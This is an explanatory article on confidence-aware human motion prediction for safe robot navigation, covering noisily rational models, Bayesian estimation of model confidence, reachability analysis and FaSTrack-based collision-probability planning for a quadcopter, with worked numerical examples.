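# Confidence-aware human motion prediction for safe robot planning

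## Predicting where a person will walk, and why a wrong model is dangerous

Confidence-aware human motion prediction is a group of methods for forecasting where a person near a robot will be over the next few seconds. The robot compares each forecast with what the person then does, and widens its forecasts when the two stop matching. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed the approach in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018). Researchers are still developing it. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) uses hardware acceleration to speed up the inference.

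The running example in the 2018 paper is a small quadcopter that has to cross a room, 3.66 metres square, where someone is walking. For planning purposes, the quadcopter flies at up to 0.25 metres per second in each direction, while the person either stands still or walks at about 1 metre per second. A collision occurs whenever the quadcopter is inside a 0.3-metre square centred on the person, even if it is above her head. Fisac and colleagues assume that she does not react to the robot. She can cross the floor in under four seconds, while the quadcopter needs almost fifteen, so it can't count on a late dodge and has to choose a path early that will still be clear when she arrives.

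### Prediction by goals

Most people who cross a room are on their way to something in it. A robot can exploit this by keeping a goal set, a finite list of destinations that the person may be walking to (in the quadcopter example, places in the room that people often visit). The person's state $x$ is her position on the floor, and her action $u$ is her next step, which has a length and a direction. For a goal $g$, the robot scores each possible step by its value

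$$Q(x, u; g) = -\lVert u \rVert - \lVert x + u - g \rVert .$$

This is the negative of the sum of the step's length and the straight-line distance left to $g$ after the step. Steps along the straight line to $g$ score highest, and each metre that a detour adds lowers the score by one.

Nobody walks in perfectly straight lines, so the robot turns the scores into probabilities instead of betting everything on the best step. The noisily rational model does this with an exponential:

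$$P(u \mid x; \beta, g) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u;g)}}{\sum_{\tilde u} e^{\beta Q(x,\tilde u;g)}} .$$

The denominator sums over all the steps she could take, so that the probabilities add up to one. The coefficient $\beta \geq 0$ sets how steeply the probability falls as steps get worse.

A small calculation shows how much depends on it. Suppose the goal is 4 metres straight ahead and the person can take a one-metre step in any of four directions. The step ahead scores −4, a step to either side about −5.12, and a step back −6. The formula then gives:

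| | β = 0.05 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step ahead | 26% | 56% | 99.997% |
| Step to the left | 25% | 18% | 0.0013% |
| Step to the right | 25% | 18% | 0.0013% |
| Step back | 24% | 8% | practically zero |

The values 0.05 and 10 are the ones that Fisac and colleagues used for a robot that barely relies on its model and for one that relies on it heavily. At $\beta = 10$, a step to the left is an event of about one in 75,000. (Standing still would score −4 as well, the same as the step ahead, because this $Q$ counts distance and ignores time. The table leaves it out.)

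The formula came to robotics partly from cognitive science. In *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007) wanted to explain how people guess what someone else is trying to do. They modeled this as inverse planning, which works backward from observed actions to the goal that best explains them. They used the same exponential rule, which they called a "Boltzmann policy", and described $\beta$ as controlling how likely the agent is to leave the rational path "for unexplained reasons".

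Their opening example is a woman who walks down a street, stops, turns and runs back the way she came. A model that assumes one fixed goal can only treat the turn as noise, while one that lets her goal change can explain it. The researchers had 16 people watch a dot, introduced as an alien, move among three goals and rate which one it was heading for. The single-goal model's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.83 at best, and the changing-goal model's at up to 0.98. In a second experiment, 16 other people saw a whole path and judged which goal the alien had at an earlier point. The gap was much wider in this experiment. With $\beta$ at 0.25, the correlation was 0.60 for the single-goal model and between 0.87 and 0.95 for the changing-goal versions. These results are about how observers interpret movement, so they don't show that people actually walk this way. They do suggest that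 observers who see odd behaviour readily suppose a goal they had not considered a moment before.

Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues applied this approach to real pedestrians in *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians* (2009), assuming that people act efficiently to reach their intended destinations. They learned a cost from recorded behaviour instead of specifying one, such as distance, by hand. The learned cost is a function of features of the environment, so it still applies after someone rearranges the room. To turn costs into probabilities, they used the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the least committal distribution that fits the recorded behaviour. *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* (2019), a survey of the field, calls this work influential, but *Pedestrian Prediction by Planning using Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out that someone must locate the possible destinations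 beforehand.

### From single steps to a map of the floor

A planner needs to know where the person will be, and the formula above only covers her next step. The robot gets from one to the other by repetition. It divides the floor into cells and puts all the probability on the cell where she stands now. From there it sends each neighbouring cell the share that the formula gives to the step leading there. Then it does the same from every cell that now holds some probability, and adds up the shares wherever two routes meet:

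$$P(x^{\tau+1}) = \sum_{x,\,u \,:\, x + u = x^{\tau+1}} P(u \mid x; \beta, g)\, P(x^{\tau} = x) .$$

The result is an occupancy prediction, which gives the probability that the person will be in each cell at each future moment. If there are several possible goals, the robot computes one prediction per goal and averages them, weighting each by that goal's estimated probability given the person's steps so far. A high $\beta$ concentrates the probability along narrow paths towards the goals, while a low $\beta$ spreads it broadly around the person.

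The forward reachable set contains every position a person could reach by a given time under the actions the model allows, without assigning probabilities to those positions. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) calls it the full forward reachable set when the model allows every action. For someone who walks at 1 metre per second in any direction, the set is a disc whose radius grows by 1 metre every second. If she starts in the middle of the quadcopter's room, the disc covers the entire floor after 2.6 seconds. The quadcopter can fly about 65 centimetres along one axis in that time.

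### What happens when the robot relies on the model

A robot that treats its occupancy prediction as correct will fly efficiently and, as long as the person really is walking to one of the listed goals, safely. The danger arises when the goal set is misspecified, meaning that it lacks her real destination. Suppose the list has two goals, both 4 metres ahead of her, one 3 metres to the left and the other 3 metres to the right, and she is heading for a point midway between them. Walking straight ahead is a detour on the way to either goal, so with $\beta$ at 10, her first one-metre step ahead gets about 9% of the weight of a step aimed directly at a goal. The second gets under 3% and the third about 0.4%. The robot therefore increasingly treats the floor in front of her as free, even though she is certain to walk there.

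The robot cannot solve this problem by inferring which of the two goals she has in mind. Each step she takes straight ahead fits the left goal exactly as badly as the right one, so the odds stay fifty-fifty however long the robot watches. Bansal and colleagues tested a case of this kind, with a somewhat different model of the noise in the person's behavior, and the robot that planned with the ordinary probabilistic predictor collided with her.

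The other standard example is an obstacle that the robot has not seen. The goal set may be complete, and the robot may even know which goal the person wants, but its $Q$ measures a straight line through an obstacle she will walk around. Fisac and colleagues use the example of a coffee spill on the floor. A robot with $\beta = 10$ that doesn't know about the spill gives the sidestep, which is the obvious move to the person, the one-in-75,000 probability from the table. The same paper also mentions people who fit no list of destinations, such as someone pacing while on the phone or looking for a misplaced object.

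The model could be repaired by adding goals or by retraining it on what the person is doing. This helps when the robot can sense what the model is missing and has enough data to learn it. But no list of goals will be complete, and a robot that has watched someone for a few seconds has very little data. Fisac and colleagues warn that refining the model online with so little data risks overfitting.

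### What happens when the robot guards against everything

The opposite policy is to keep out of the full forward reachable set. If the limits on the person's speed are right, a wrong guess about her goals cannot then cause a collision. But the robot may have nowhere to go, as in the room where the disc fills the floor in 2.6 seconds. Much of the later research looks for a smaller set to avoid; *Robust Predictive Motion Planning by Learning Obstacle Uncertainty* (2024) describes a family of methods that replace the worst-case set with a subset of it. Das and Ornik (2026), in *Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty*, note that reachable sets for an imperfectly known system can also be too slow to compute, as well as too conservative, for a robot that replans often. They compute only how far an agent can get in one chosen direction, such as towards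 the robot, which was about three times faster in their test on a simplified bicycle model.

When a robot finds every path unsafe, it stops, or swerves for no good reason. Trautman and Krause (2010) discussed this "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the robot* and called the behaviour suboptimal because a usable path typically exists. Forecasts that extend a person's current velocity quickly become uninformative, since their uncertainty grows with every step without a new measurement. The natural diagnosis is that the predictions are too uncertain, so sharper ones should unfreeze the robot.

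Trautman and Krause disagreed. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013), his thesis, Trautman argues that better predictions of individuals can help only so much. Suppose the robot knows exactly where everybody will walk. It still has to find a gap between those paths. The floor has a fixed area, so as more people cross it, fewer gaps remain and the robot's best path gets worse without limit. Any uncertainty about the paths can only make this worse. Real crowds remain passable because people make room for one another, and a robot that leaves this out of its predictions will freeze once the crowd is dense enough. Over 488 runs in a university dining hall, Trautman found that a planner without a model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best of his cooperative planners.

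I think a wide prediction and the assumption that people won't step aside can each leave a robot without a path, depending on the setting. With one person and one quadcopter, the width of the prediction decides whether a path is left, and assuming that she won't step aside is merely cautious. In a packed cafeteria, that assumption blocks the robot. The noisily rational model can take interaction into account. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds* (2024) extends the maximum-entropy approach to several people at once, and on data from a busy campus intersection, the extended model predicted their paths more accurately than the single-person version.

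### Two readings of β

*Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* (Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) proposes a middle course between these policies, in which the robot uses its model's current accuracy to decide how much confidence to place in the next predictions, and so how cautious to be. The noisily rational formula already contains a parameter that can be adjusted to reflect this confidence.

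Traditionally, $\beta$ is the rationality coefficient, a property of the person. At $\beta = 0$ she picks steps at random, and as $\beta$ goes to infinity she always picks the best one. Fisac and colleagues keep the formula but interpret $\beta$ as model confidence, meaning how well the robot's model explains her motion at the moment. If a woman turns round in the street to post a letter, for example, a low $\beta$ means that the robot's goal set is missing the mailbox, not that she has become irrational. An engineer might reasonably fit a person's rationality only once, but a model's fit can deteriorate within a few steps and recover just as fast, so the robot has to re-estimate $\beta$ from each new observation.

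A low $\beta$ indicates that something is wrong with the prediction, but not what. An unknown door and an unseen puddle both lower $\beta$, and in both cases the prediction spreads out without shifting towards where she is actually going. Even a $\beta$ of zero does not protect against every possible movement. In the four-direction example, it makes all four directions equally likely at each step, so the probability of four steps straight ahead is 1 in 256, or 0.4%. That is below the 1% collision probability at which the planner in the 2018 paper starts to reject a point, yet a person on her way to an unlisted door will walk straight ahead. The full forward reachable set would include the spot four steps ahead regardless of its probability. The robot reduces the danger by restarting its prediction from her new position after every observation, provided that it has left itself enough distance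 to use the correction.

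## Estimating confidence from each step a person takes

A robot that treats $\beta$ as model confidence has to estimate it while the person is walking. In Fisac and colleagues' method, the robot repeatedly identifies the step the person has just taken, updates its belief about $\beta$, slightly reduces the weight of older evidence, and makes a new forecast. Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues (2018), in *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance*, run much the same loop separately for each person in the room.

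### From two positions to a belief about β

The robot measures the person's position with its sensors and infers her action by running its motion model backwards. Suppose she was at (2.0, 1.0) half a second ago and is now at (2.3, 1.4), in metres. She has moved 0.3 metres along the first axis and 0.4 metres along the second, or 0.5 metres in a straight line. Her action was therefore a walk at 1 metre per second, about 53 degrees from the first axis.

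This method works only if the robot can recover a person's action from the observed positions alone. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* states this requirement as differential flatness of the motion model and notes that earlier work had left it unstated. A model in which people choose a speed and a direction meets the requirement. It would no longer do so if the action also included where the person is looking, because the robot cannot determine gaze from two positions.

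Next comes $\beta$ itself. It could be any number from zero upwards, and Fisac and colleagues consider an update over that whole range too slow for real time. They keep about ten candidate values instead, spaced on a logarithmic scale. That spacing makes sense because moving $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 changes the forecast a great deal, while moving it from 10 to 10.9 changes almost nothing. The robot's belief $b(\beta)$ assigns each candidate a probability. When the person takes step $u$ from position $x$, the robot applies Bayes' rule:

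$$b_{\text{new}}(\beta) = \frac{P(u \mid x; \beta, g)\, b(\beta)}{\sum_{\hat\beta} P(u \mid x; \hat\beta, g)\, b(\hat\beta)} .$$

The update multiplies the probability of each candidate value of $\beta$ by the probability that the noisily rational model, using that value, had given to the step the person actually took. The denominator rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Here is a small case with the same $Q$ as before. The robot knows of one goal, 10 metres straight ahead of the person. She takes one-metre steps in four directions, and the robot considers three candidates for $\beta$, each with a starting probability of one third. Before her first step, the model gives these probabilities:

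| | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step ahead | 27.6% | 54.5% | 99.99% |
| Step to the left | 24.9% | 19.1% | 0.003% |
| Step to the right | 24.9% | 19.1% | 0.003% |
| Step back | 22.6% | 7.4% | practically zero |

She steps ahead. The three candidates started with equal probabilities, so the robot only has to rescale the top row to sum to 1, and the belief becomes 0.15, 0.30 and 0.55. The probability of $\beta = 10$ rises only modestly because a step ahead is also the most likely step under the other two values.

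Now she steps to the left. The probabilities at 9 metres from the goal are almost the same as in the table, and the belief becomes 0.40, 0.60 and 0.00015. This step lowers the probability of $\beta = 10$ from 55% to about 0.015%.

The size of that drop depends heavily on the step being one metre long. If the robot had observed the same metre to the left as ten steps of 10 centimetres, each step would have been only slightly worse than an equally short step ahead, and the whole metre would have divided the odds of $\beta = 10$ against $\beta = 1$ by about 17 instead of about 7,000. So the speed at which a robot loses confidence is partly a design choice. Whoever sets the time step has to choose the candidate values of $\beta$ to match, and a value that means high confidence in one system can mean something else in another.

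The formula for $Q$ matters in the same way. The grocery-store example in the 2026 paper uses squared distances, with 0.1, 0.5 and 1.5 as the candidate values of $\beta$. If the distance is measured after the step, a one-metre step sideways is 20 units worse than one toward the goal when the goal is 10 metres away, but only 4 units worse when it is 2 metres away. The same $\beta$ therefore gives a much more confident forecast far from the goal than close to it.

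### Letting old evidence fade

Suppose she walks straight ahead again after the step to the left. Each step ahead multiplies the odds of $\beta = 10$ against $\beta = 1$ by about 1.84. After eight such steps, she is within a metre and a half of the goal, but the probability of $\beta = 10$ is still only 3.5%. If the goal were farther away and the odds kept growing at that rate, the probability would pass 50% after 14 steps and 90% after 18.

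Bayes' rule in this form assumes that $\beta$ has one true value that never changes, which does not suit the fit of a model. Fisac and colleagues therefore treat $\beta$ as the hidden state of a hidden Markov model, meaning a quantity that the robot cannot observe directly and that may change between observations. Between one update and the next, they move the belief slightly towards uniform. The simplest way to write this, for $N$ candidates, is

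$$b(\beta) \leftarrow (1-\varepsilon)\, b(\beta) + \frac{\varepsilon}{N} .$$

They call this uniform smoothing and say it reduces the weight of older observations, but they give no value for the rate $\varepsilon$. The next table repeats the example with two rates, each applied between one step and the next throughout, and shows the probability of $\beta = 10$.

| Steps ahead since the step to the left | No smoothing | ε = 1% | ε = 10% |
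|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015% | 0.015% | 0.014% |
| 2 | 0.07% | 2.3% | 19% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 10% | 51% |
| 6 | 1.0% | 29% | 77% |
| 8 | 3.5% | 60% | 89% |

With 10% smoothing ($\varepsilon = 10\%$), four ordinary steps are enough to make $\beta = 10$ the most probable candidate again. Smoothing makes so much difference because every candidate starts the next update with a probability of at least 3.3%, over 200 times what $\beta = 10$ had left after the step to the left.

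After a long stretch of ordinary walking, smoothing makes the robot more cautious. When a person has walked 20 steps straight down a long corridor, those steps have built up so much evidence that, without smoothing, one sidestep still leaves $\beta = 10$ with a probability above 95%, and the robot keeps forecasting as it did before. With 10% smoothing, the same sidestep takes that probability below 0.2%. The drawback is that the probability of $\beta = 10$ levels off at about 95% in this example, however closely the person follows the model. I would still want a fair amount of smoothing in a robot that flies near people, since the danger lies in being overconfident after a long straight walk.

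Bansal and colleagues computed how long a similar robot needs to become confident. Their robot considers only two possibilities, that a person walks almost straight ahead or that she moves in random directions, and initially gives the first a 10% probability. If she walks straight, the robot needs 3.2 seconds to reach 90%. If she keeps 15 degrees off the line, the least informative walk that the calculation allows, it needs 11.2 seconds. The researchers suggest that the robot guard against both possibilities until the longer time has passed. Because the calculation assumes a noise level, these times don't show how long a robot would need with real pedestrians, but they do show that a robot's confidence depends on how clearly a person's path fits one possibility as well as on how long the robot has watched.

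Rounding is a more practical problem. A long run of badly predicted steps can shrink a candidate's probability until the computer stores it as zero. It then stays at zero, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it. Smoothing prevents this, as does storing the logarithms of the probabilities, which the 2026 system does to keep its updates numerically stable.

### From the belief to a forecast

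The previous section showed how the robot rolls a person's position forward for one value of $\beta$, by passing probability from cell to cell. With a belief over several values, it makes one such forecast for each and averages them:

$$P(x^{\tau}) = \sum_{\beta} b(\beta)\, P(x^{\tau} \mid \beta) .$$

In the example without smoothing, the forecast for her next step changes like this:

| | After one step ahead | After the step to the left as well |
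|---|---|---|
| Ahead | 75% | 44% |
| Left | 9% | 20% |
| Right | 9% | 23% |
| Back | 6% | 13% |

A robot that kept $\beta$ fixed at 10 would still assign more than 99.9% probability to a step ahead. The averaged forecast is much wider, so a planner that rejects points where the collision probability exceeds a threshold will now avoid more of the floor.

The forecast depends on when the robot averages over $\beta$. Suppose the robot has seen a person take one step ahead and wants the probability that she takes four more. If it makes a complete forecast for each $\beta$ and then averages the forecasts, it gets 58%. If it averages the probabilities for each step first and then multiplies those averages, it gets 33%. The second method in effect draws a new $\beta$ for every future step, so a person the model fits well now might not fit it a second later. The algorithm in the 2026 paper uses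 the first method. It simulates many possible walkers, drawing a $\beta$ and a goal for each at the start and keeping them fixed for the whole forecast.

Both methods update the belief only when a real observation arrives. Their forecasts don't account for what the robot will learn from later observations, so a forecast three seconds ahead is as wide as if the robot were to observe nothing more in that time. The 2026 paper gives a practical reason for this: the beliefs about different goals and values of $\beta$ depend on one another, which makes them hard to update in parallel inside a forecast.

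### Estimating the goal and the confidence together

So far the robot has had only one goal in mind, and with a single goal every surprising step counts against the model. If the list has several goals, a step to the left may just mean that she is going somewhere else on the list. To tell these apart, Fisac and colleagues keep a joint belief $b(\beta, g)$, with one probability for every combination of a confidence value and a goal. (They write $\theta$ where this formula has $g$, since the method also works for other parameters, such as whether a driver is cautious or aggressive.) The update is the same rule applied to pairs:

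$$b_{\text{new}}(\beta, g) = \frac{P(u \mid x; \beta, g)\, b(\beta, g)}{\sum_{\hat\beta, \hat g} P(u \mid x; \hat\beta, \hat g)\, b(\hat\beta, \hat g)} .$$

Suppose the example has a second goal, 10 metres to the person's left, and her first step is to the left. With only the goal ahead on the list, that step would cut the probability of $\beta = 10$ from 33% to 0.006%. With both goals on the list, the robot infers that she is probably heading for the left goal (81%), and its confidence rises, with the probability of $\beta = 10$ increasing to 44%.

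Separate beliefs about $\beta$ and the goal would need less memory, but they would not record how the two are related. Her step to the left has practically ruled out that she is walking efficiently to the goal ahead. The joint belief gives this a probability of about 0.001%, but multiplying the probabilities from the separate beliefs gives almost 9%. The 2026 paper therefore keeps the joint belief, so that each goal can have its own distribution over $\beta$. With five values of $\beta$ and 21 goals, as in one of its experiments, the joint belief has only 105 numbers.

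The joint belief also partly solves the problem of a person who walks midway between two listed goals. Her steps don't show which goal she wants, but they are an inefficient way to reach either one, and a robot that also estimates $\beta$ can detect that. If she can step in any direction, her first three steps are roughly 500 times as likely under $\beta = 1$ as under $\beta = 10$. The robot still has no information about the third goal, but it can detect that its two listed goals don't explain her motion well.

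A joint belief is practical when the unknown parameter has a short list of possible values. It isn't when the parameter is a continuous quantity or the weights of a neural network. For these cases Fisac and colleagues propose a cheaper version. The robot keeps a single running estimate $\bar\theta$ of the parameters, updates it by whatever method suits them, and runs Bayes' rule on $\beta$ alone as if $\bar\theta$ were correct:

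$$\bar b_{\text{new}}(\beta) = \frac{P(u \mid x; \beta, \bar\theta)\, \bar b(\beta)}{\sum_{\hat\beta} P(u \mid x; \hat\beta, \bar\theta)\, \bar b(\hat\beta)} .$$

The quadcopter keeps a running average of the person's recent walking speed and uses the current average both to update $\beta$ and to forecast the person's motion.

The weakness is that $\beta$ also reflects any error in the goal estimate. If a robot that keeps a running estimate of the goal still favors the goal ahead when she turns left, its confidence falls to 0.006%, as it did with only one goal on the list. The error makes the robot more cautious, which is usually better than making it overconfident, and the drop can even be useful. Fisac and colleagues suggest that a robot that can't re-estimate its parameters all the time should do so when its confidence falls.

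### Why low confidence is not the worst case

Even $\beta = 0$ does not guard against every movement. Bajcsy and colleagues describe $\beta$ as governing the variance of the predicted actions, and at zero the prediction for each step is as uncertain as the model allows. However, this uncertainty adds up slowly over several steps. The following is derived from the model, not from experiments.

At $\beta = 0$, each one-metre step goes in a random direction, independently of the steps before it. After $n$ steps she stands at $S_n = u_1 + \dots + u_n$, and her average squared distance from the start is

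$$\mathbb{E}\lVert S_n \rVert^2 = \sum_{i} \mathbb{E}\lVert u_i \rVert^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} \mathbb{E}[u_i \cdot u_j] = n .$$

The first sum contributes one square metre per step. The second is zero, because two independent random steps are as likely to cancel as to reinforce each other. The root-mean-square distance is therefore $\sqrt{n}$ metres, or about 3.2 metres after ten steps. Someone walking to an unlisted door has covered 10 metres by then.

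Slightly higher values of $\beta$ don't help much in predicting her movement either, because they shift the forecast towards the known goal, and her door may be in another direction. If the probabilities stayed at their values 10 metres from that goal, the average predicted position would move towards it by half a metre in ten steps at $\beta = 0.1$ and by 4.7 metres at $\beta = 1$.

Shorter time steps widen the gap. If a person walks a total distance $d$ in $n$ equal steps, each in a random direction, the root-mean-square distance from the start is $d/\sqrt{n}$, so dividing the same ten metres into 40 steps instead of ten halves the spread to 1.6 metres. The 2026 system forecasts six steps of half a second each. For someone walking at 1 metre per second, random directions would give a spread of about 1.2 metres at the end of the forecast, although the person could be 3 metres away. The paper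 presents finer time steps as an advantage because they let the planner respond to subtle changes in behaviour. That is reasonable when confidence is high, but when confidence is low, finer steps narrow a forecast that should be wide.

The radius of the full forward reachable set grows in proportion to time, so a purposeful walker stays inside it. The slides for Fridovich-Keil and colleagues describe confidence-aware prediction as a way to choose which part of that set the robot should avoid. At low $\beta$, that part lies around the person's present position, and a purposeful walker soon leaves it.

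The noisily rational model assumes that a person's steps are independent, so it treats each deviation from its predictions as fresh noise. This is a fair description of someone dodging a bee, which Fisac and colleagues mention as a reason a person's next moves might become hard to predict. But a person walking to a door the model doesn't list deviates in the same direction every time. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) can detect such a systematic deviation and predict more of it, because it places a prior over whole policies, meaning complete rules for what a person does in each situation, and updates it from her actions during a single episode. This takes far more computation than estimating a single number, since the space of policies is continuous and high-dimensional, and the method needs generative and sequence models to search it.

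One could also drop exact probabilities and have the forecast include every sequence of sufficiently likely actions, as Bansal and colleagues do. Such a forecast can include ten steps straight ahead without assigning that sequence a high probability.

### Where β gives no warning, or the wrong one

A drop in $\beta$ gives the robot little information about where the person is going. After she steps left, the robot assigns a slightly higher probability to a step right (23%) than to another step left (20%), because the only goal in its model is now ahead of her and a little to the right. If she is heading for a door on the left, the robot's forecast has spread out but still favors the wrong direction.

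In a worse case, confidence rises even though the goal set is misspecified. This can happen when her real destination is a few metres behind the known goal, on the same line. Every step she takes towards it is also a perfect step towards the known goal. Without smoothing, the probability of $\beta = 10$ reaches 95% after five steps and 99.7% when she arrives at the known goal. The robot then predicts with near certainty that she will stay there. (The four-step model has no option to stand still, so it predicts that she will step off the goal and straight back on.) The robot therefore treats the floor behind the goal as free when she is about to walk there.

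Her first step past the goal doesn't change the robot's estimate of $\beta$, because all four steps from the goal are equally bad and every value of $\beta$ gives each of them a probability of 25%. Her second step lowers the probability of $\beta = 10$ to less than 0.001%, but by then she is 2 metres into the space that the robot had considered free. No method that relies only on her steps could have warned the robot earlier, because she walked to the known goal exactly as someone who meant to stop there would.

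To keep the robot from carrying its confidence past the goal, *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction* resets the joint belief to uniform once a person has left a goal. In the example, this would return the probability of $\beta = 10$ to one third as soon as the robot noticed that she had left, without waiting for the second step. The rule is sensible, but it also discards whatever the robot had learned about her. Experiments with this rule still produced near-misses between the robot and people, which the paper attributes to tracking inaccuracies and mismatches between the model and the people it described.

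## Planning a quadcopter's path with a collision threshold

The forecasts give the robot the probability that a person will be in each cell of the floor at each future moment. Fisac and colleagues then look for the route that minimizes a combination of distance and flying time while keeping the probability of a collision below a threshold. They leave the threshold to the robot's designer or operator, and use 1% in their own system. A threshold of zero would be of little use because the noisily rational formula gives every step some probability, so the robot would have to stay out of the full forward reachable set.

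The quadcopter's position is uncertain too, because it never follows its planned path exactly. Fisac and colleagues use probabilities for the person's position and a worst-case bound for how far the quadcopter strays from its path. The bound comes from FaSTrack ("Fast and Safe Tracking"), which Herbert, Chen and colleagues introduced in *FaSTrack* (2017).

### A plan that the quadcopter cannot quite follow

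A planner has to compare many candidate paths in a fraction of a second, so it uses a crude model of the robot. In the 2018 system, this model is a point that can change its velocity instantly. A real quadcopter has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways, so it overshoots corners, and wind can push it off course. Engineers commonly add a rule-of-thumb margin around obstacles to allow for these errors. In the longer version of *FaSTrack*, Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2021) argue that such a margin guarantees nothing, and their framework calculates how large the margin has to be.

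The calculation treats path-following as a pursuit game. A more realistic model of the quadcopter, which includes its velocity and tilt, chases the planner's moving point. The point evades it as well as its speed limit allows, while wind of up to a fixed strength always blows in the worst direction. Real planners don't try to evade the robot, but a bound on the distance between the quadcopter and the point that holds in this worst case also holds for any path the planner might produce. Engineers can therefore compute the bound once, before the flight and without knowing the room's layout.

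They solve the game with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which computes the states a system can be forced into and the controls that prevent this. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) explain it in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* with two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. The calculation starts from all the positions in which the aircraft are too close, then works backwards in time to find every position from which the second aircraft can bring about such a state whatever the first one does. These positions form the backward reachable set. As long as the first aircraft is outside it, a safe manoeuvre exists, and the calculation also gives that manoeuvre.

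FaSTrack uses the same machinery to find out how large a gap can become. Let $r$ be the quadcopter's state relative to the planned point, and $\ell(r)$ the distance between the two. The value $V(r,T)$ is the largest distance that will occur within a time $T$ if both sides play as well as they can. For a short time step $\Delta t$, it follows the rule

$$V(r, T+\Delta t) = \max\Big\{ \ell(r),\ \min_{u}\max_{p,\,d} V\big(r + g(r,u,p,d)\,\Delta t,\ T\big) \Big\} .$$

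Here $u$ is the quadcopter's control, $p$ is the planned point's control, $d$ is the wind, and $g$ is the rate at which the relative state changes. The worst gap from now on is either the present gap or the worst gap after the next moves. The computer starts with $V(r,0) = \ell(r)$ and applies the rule repeatedly until the values stop changing. As $\Delta t$ shrinks to zero, the rule becomes the partial differential equation that gives the method its name.

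The lowest value of $V$ is the smallest gap that the quadcopter can guarantee. The relative states with that value make up the tracking error bound, and a quadcopter that starts inside the bound can stay inside. The slope of $V$ determines the control that keeps it there, but the controller has to use that control only at the edge of the bound. Elsewhere inside the bound, it can use any control, such as one that saves energy.

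The one-dimensional version can be solved by hand. Suppose the vehicle can accelerate at up to $a$ in either direction, and let $W$ be the top speed of the planned point plus that of the wind. To keep up with a point that never turns, the vehicle must match the speed $W$. If the point then reverses, the relative speed jumps to $2W$, and their relative position shifts by $(2W)^2/2a = 2W^2/a$ before the vehicle matches the new velocity. By trailing the point before the turn, the vehicle can split this shift between the two sides, so the best bound it can guarantee is $W^2/a$ in each direction.

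A tilt of 10 degrees accelerates a quadcopter at about 1.7 metres per second squared. With wind of up to 0.1 metres per second, the formula gives a bound of 7 centimetres for a plan at 0.25 metres per second and 21 centimetres for one at 0.5. Herbert and colleagues got a bound of 81 centimetres in each direction for the faster plan, with the same tilt limit and wind. Their model also includes the time the quadcopter needs to tilt, which the formula leaves out. In both models, a faster plan needs more room, which is one reason to plan slowly even when the quadcopter could fly faster.

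The main obstacle is computing time. The solver stores $V$ on a grid. At 100 values per dimension, Herbert and colleagues' ten-dimensional model would need $10^{20}$ grid points, so they split it into one part for each direction of space. The largest part has four dimensions and would need $10^8$ points. The 2018 model splits into three parts with two dimensions each, so its tracking error bound is a box. In flight, the robot only looks up stored values. In the 2017 simulation, finding the control took about 5 milliseconds of a 25-millisecond cycle.

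Researchers have since worked on the offline step. *Parameterized Fast and Safe Tracking (FaSTrack) using Deepreach* (2024) replaces the grid with DeepReach, a neural-network solver for models with many dimensions. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a graphics-processor solver for real-time use on the robot. The values converge only if the vehicle can keep up with the planned point. For cases where it can't, Chen and colleagues derive a bound that grows with time by a known amount.

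### From a box to a probability

The 2017 system dealt with obstacles that stand still. Its planner enlarged each obstacle by the tracking error bound and then planned around the result. That doesn't work directly for a person whose future position is a spread of probabilities. For each planned point $x_R$, Fisac and colleagues instead define the set of positions in which the person could collide with the robot somewhere inside its bound:

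$$\mathcal{H}_{\mathcal{E}}(x_R) = \{\, x_H : (\tilde x_R, x_H) \in \mathcal{K} \ \text{for some}\ \tilde x_R \in x_R + \mathcal{E} \,\} .$$

$\mathcal{E}$ is the tracking error box and $\mathcal{K}$ is the set of joint positions that count as a collision. For the quadcopter, $\mathcal{H}_{\mathcal{E}}$ is a rectangle on the floor around the planned point. The length of each side is the side of the collision square (0.3 metres) plus the width of the box in that direction. For example, if we assume the box is 0.2 metres wide in both directions, the rectangle is a square with 0.5-metre sides.

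Proposition 1 of the 2018 paper says that the probability of a collision at time $\tau$ is at most the probability that the person is in this set:

$$P(\text{collision at } \tau) \leq P\big(x_H^{\tau} \in \mathcal{H}_{\mathcal{E}}(x_R^{\tau})\big) .$$

FaSTrack keeps the quadcopter inside its box, and no position in the box is close enough to hit a person outside the rectangle. A collision can therefore happen only if the person is inside the rectangle. The probability of a collision can be lower than the probability that she is inside, because she can be at the left edge of the rectangle while the quadcopter is on the right side of its box.

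A 1% threshold is more cautious when the rectangle is larger. Suppose the forecast is spread evenly over the 3.66-metre room. A planner that ignores tracking error uses a 30-centimetre square, which holds 0.67% of the probability, so it would accept every point in the room. Including tracking error widens the square to 50 centimetres, which holds 1.9%, so the planner would accept none.

In a hall 6 metres square, even the larger square would hold only 0.7% of an evenly spread forecast. That is below the 1% threshold, so the robot could fly anywhere. This is awkward for a method that relies on wide forecasts for safety. As confidence falls, the forecast widens and more points exceed 1%, so the robot at first keeps its distance. If the probability spreads much further, no point exceeds the threshold.

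### Rejecting points and planning again

The planner builds a tree of candidate points, each with a position and a time. For each point, it works out the rectangle and adds up the forecast probability inside it at that time. Fisac and colleagues describe this as integrating the tracking error bound over the predicted distribution. If the total exceeds 1%, the planner discards the point and every path through it. The same position may be acceptable three seconds later, so the quadcopter can wait and cross behind the person.

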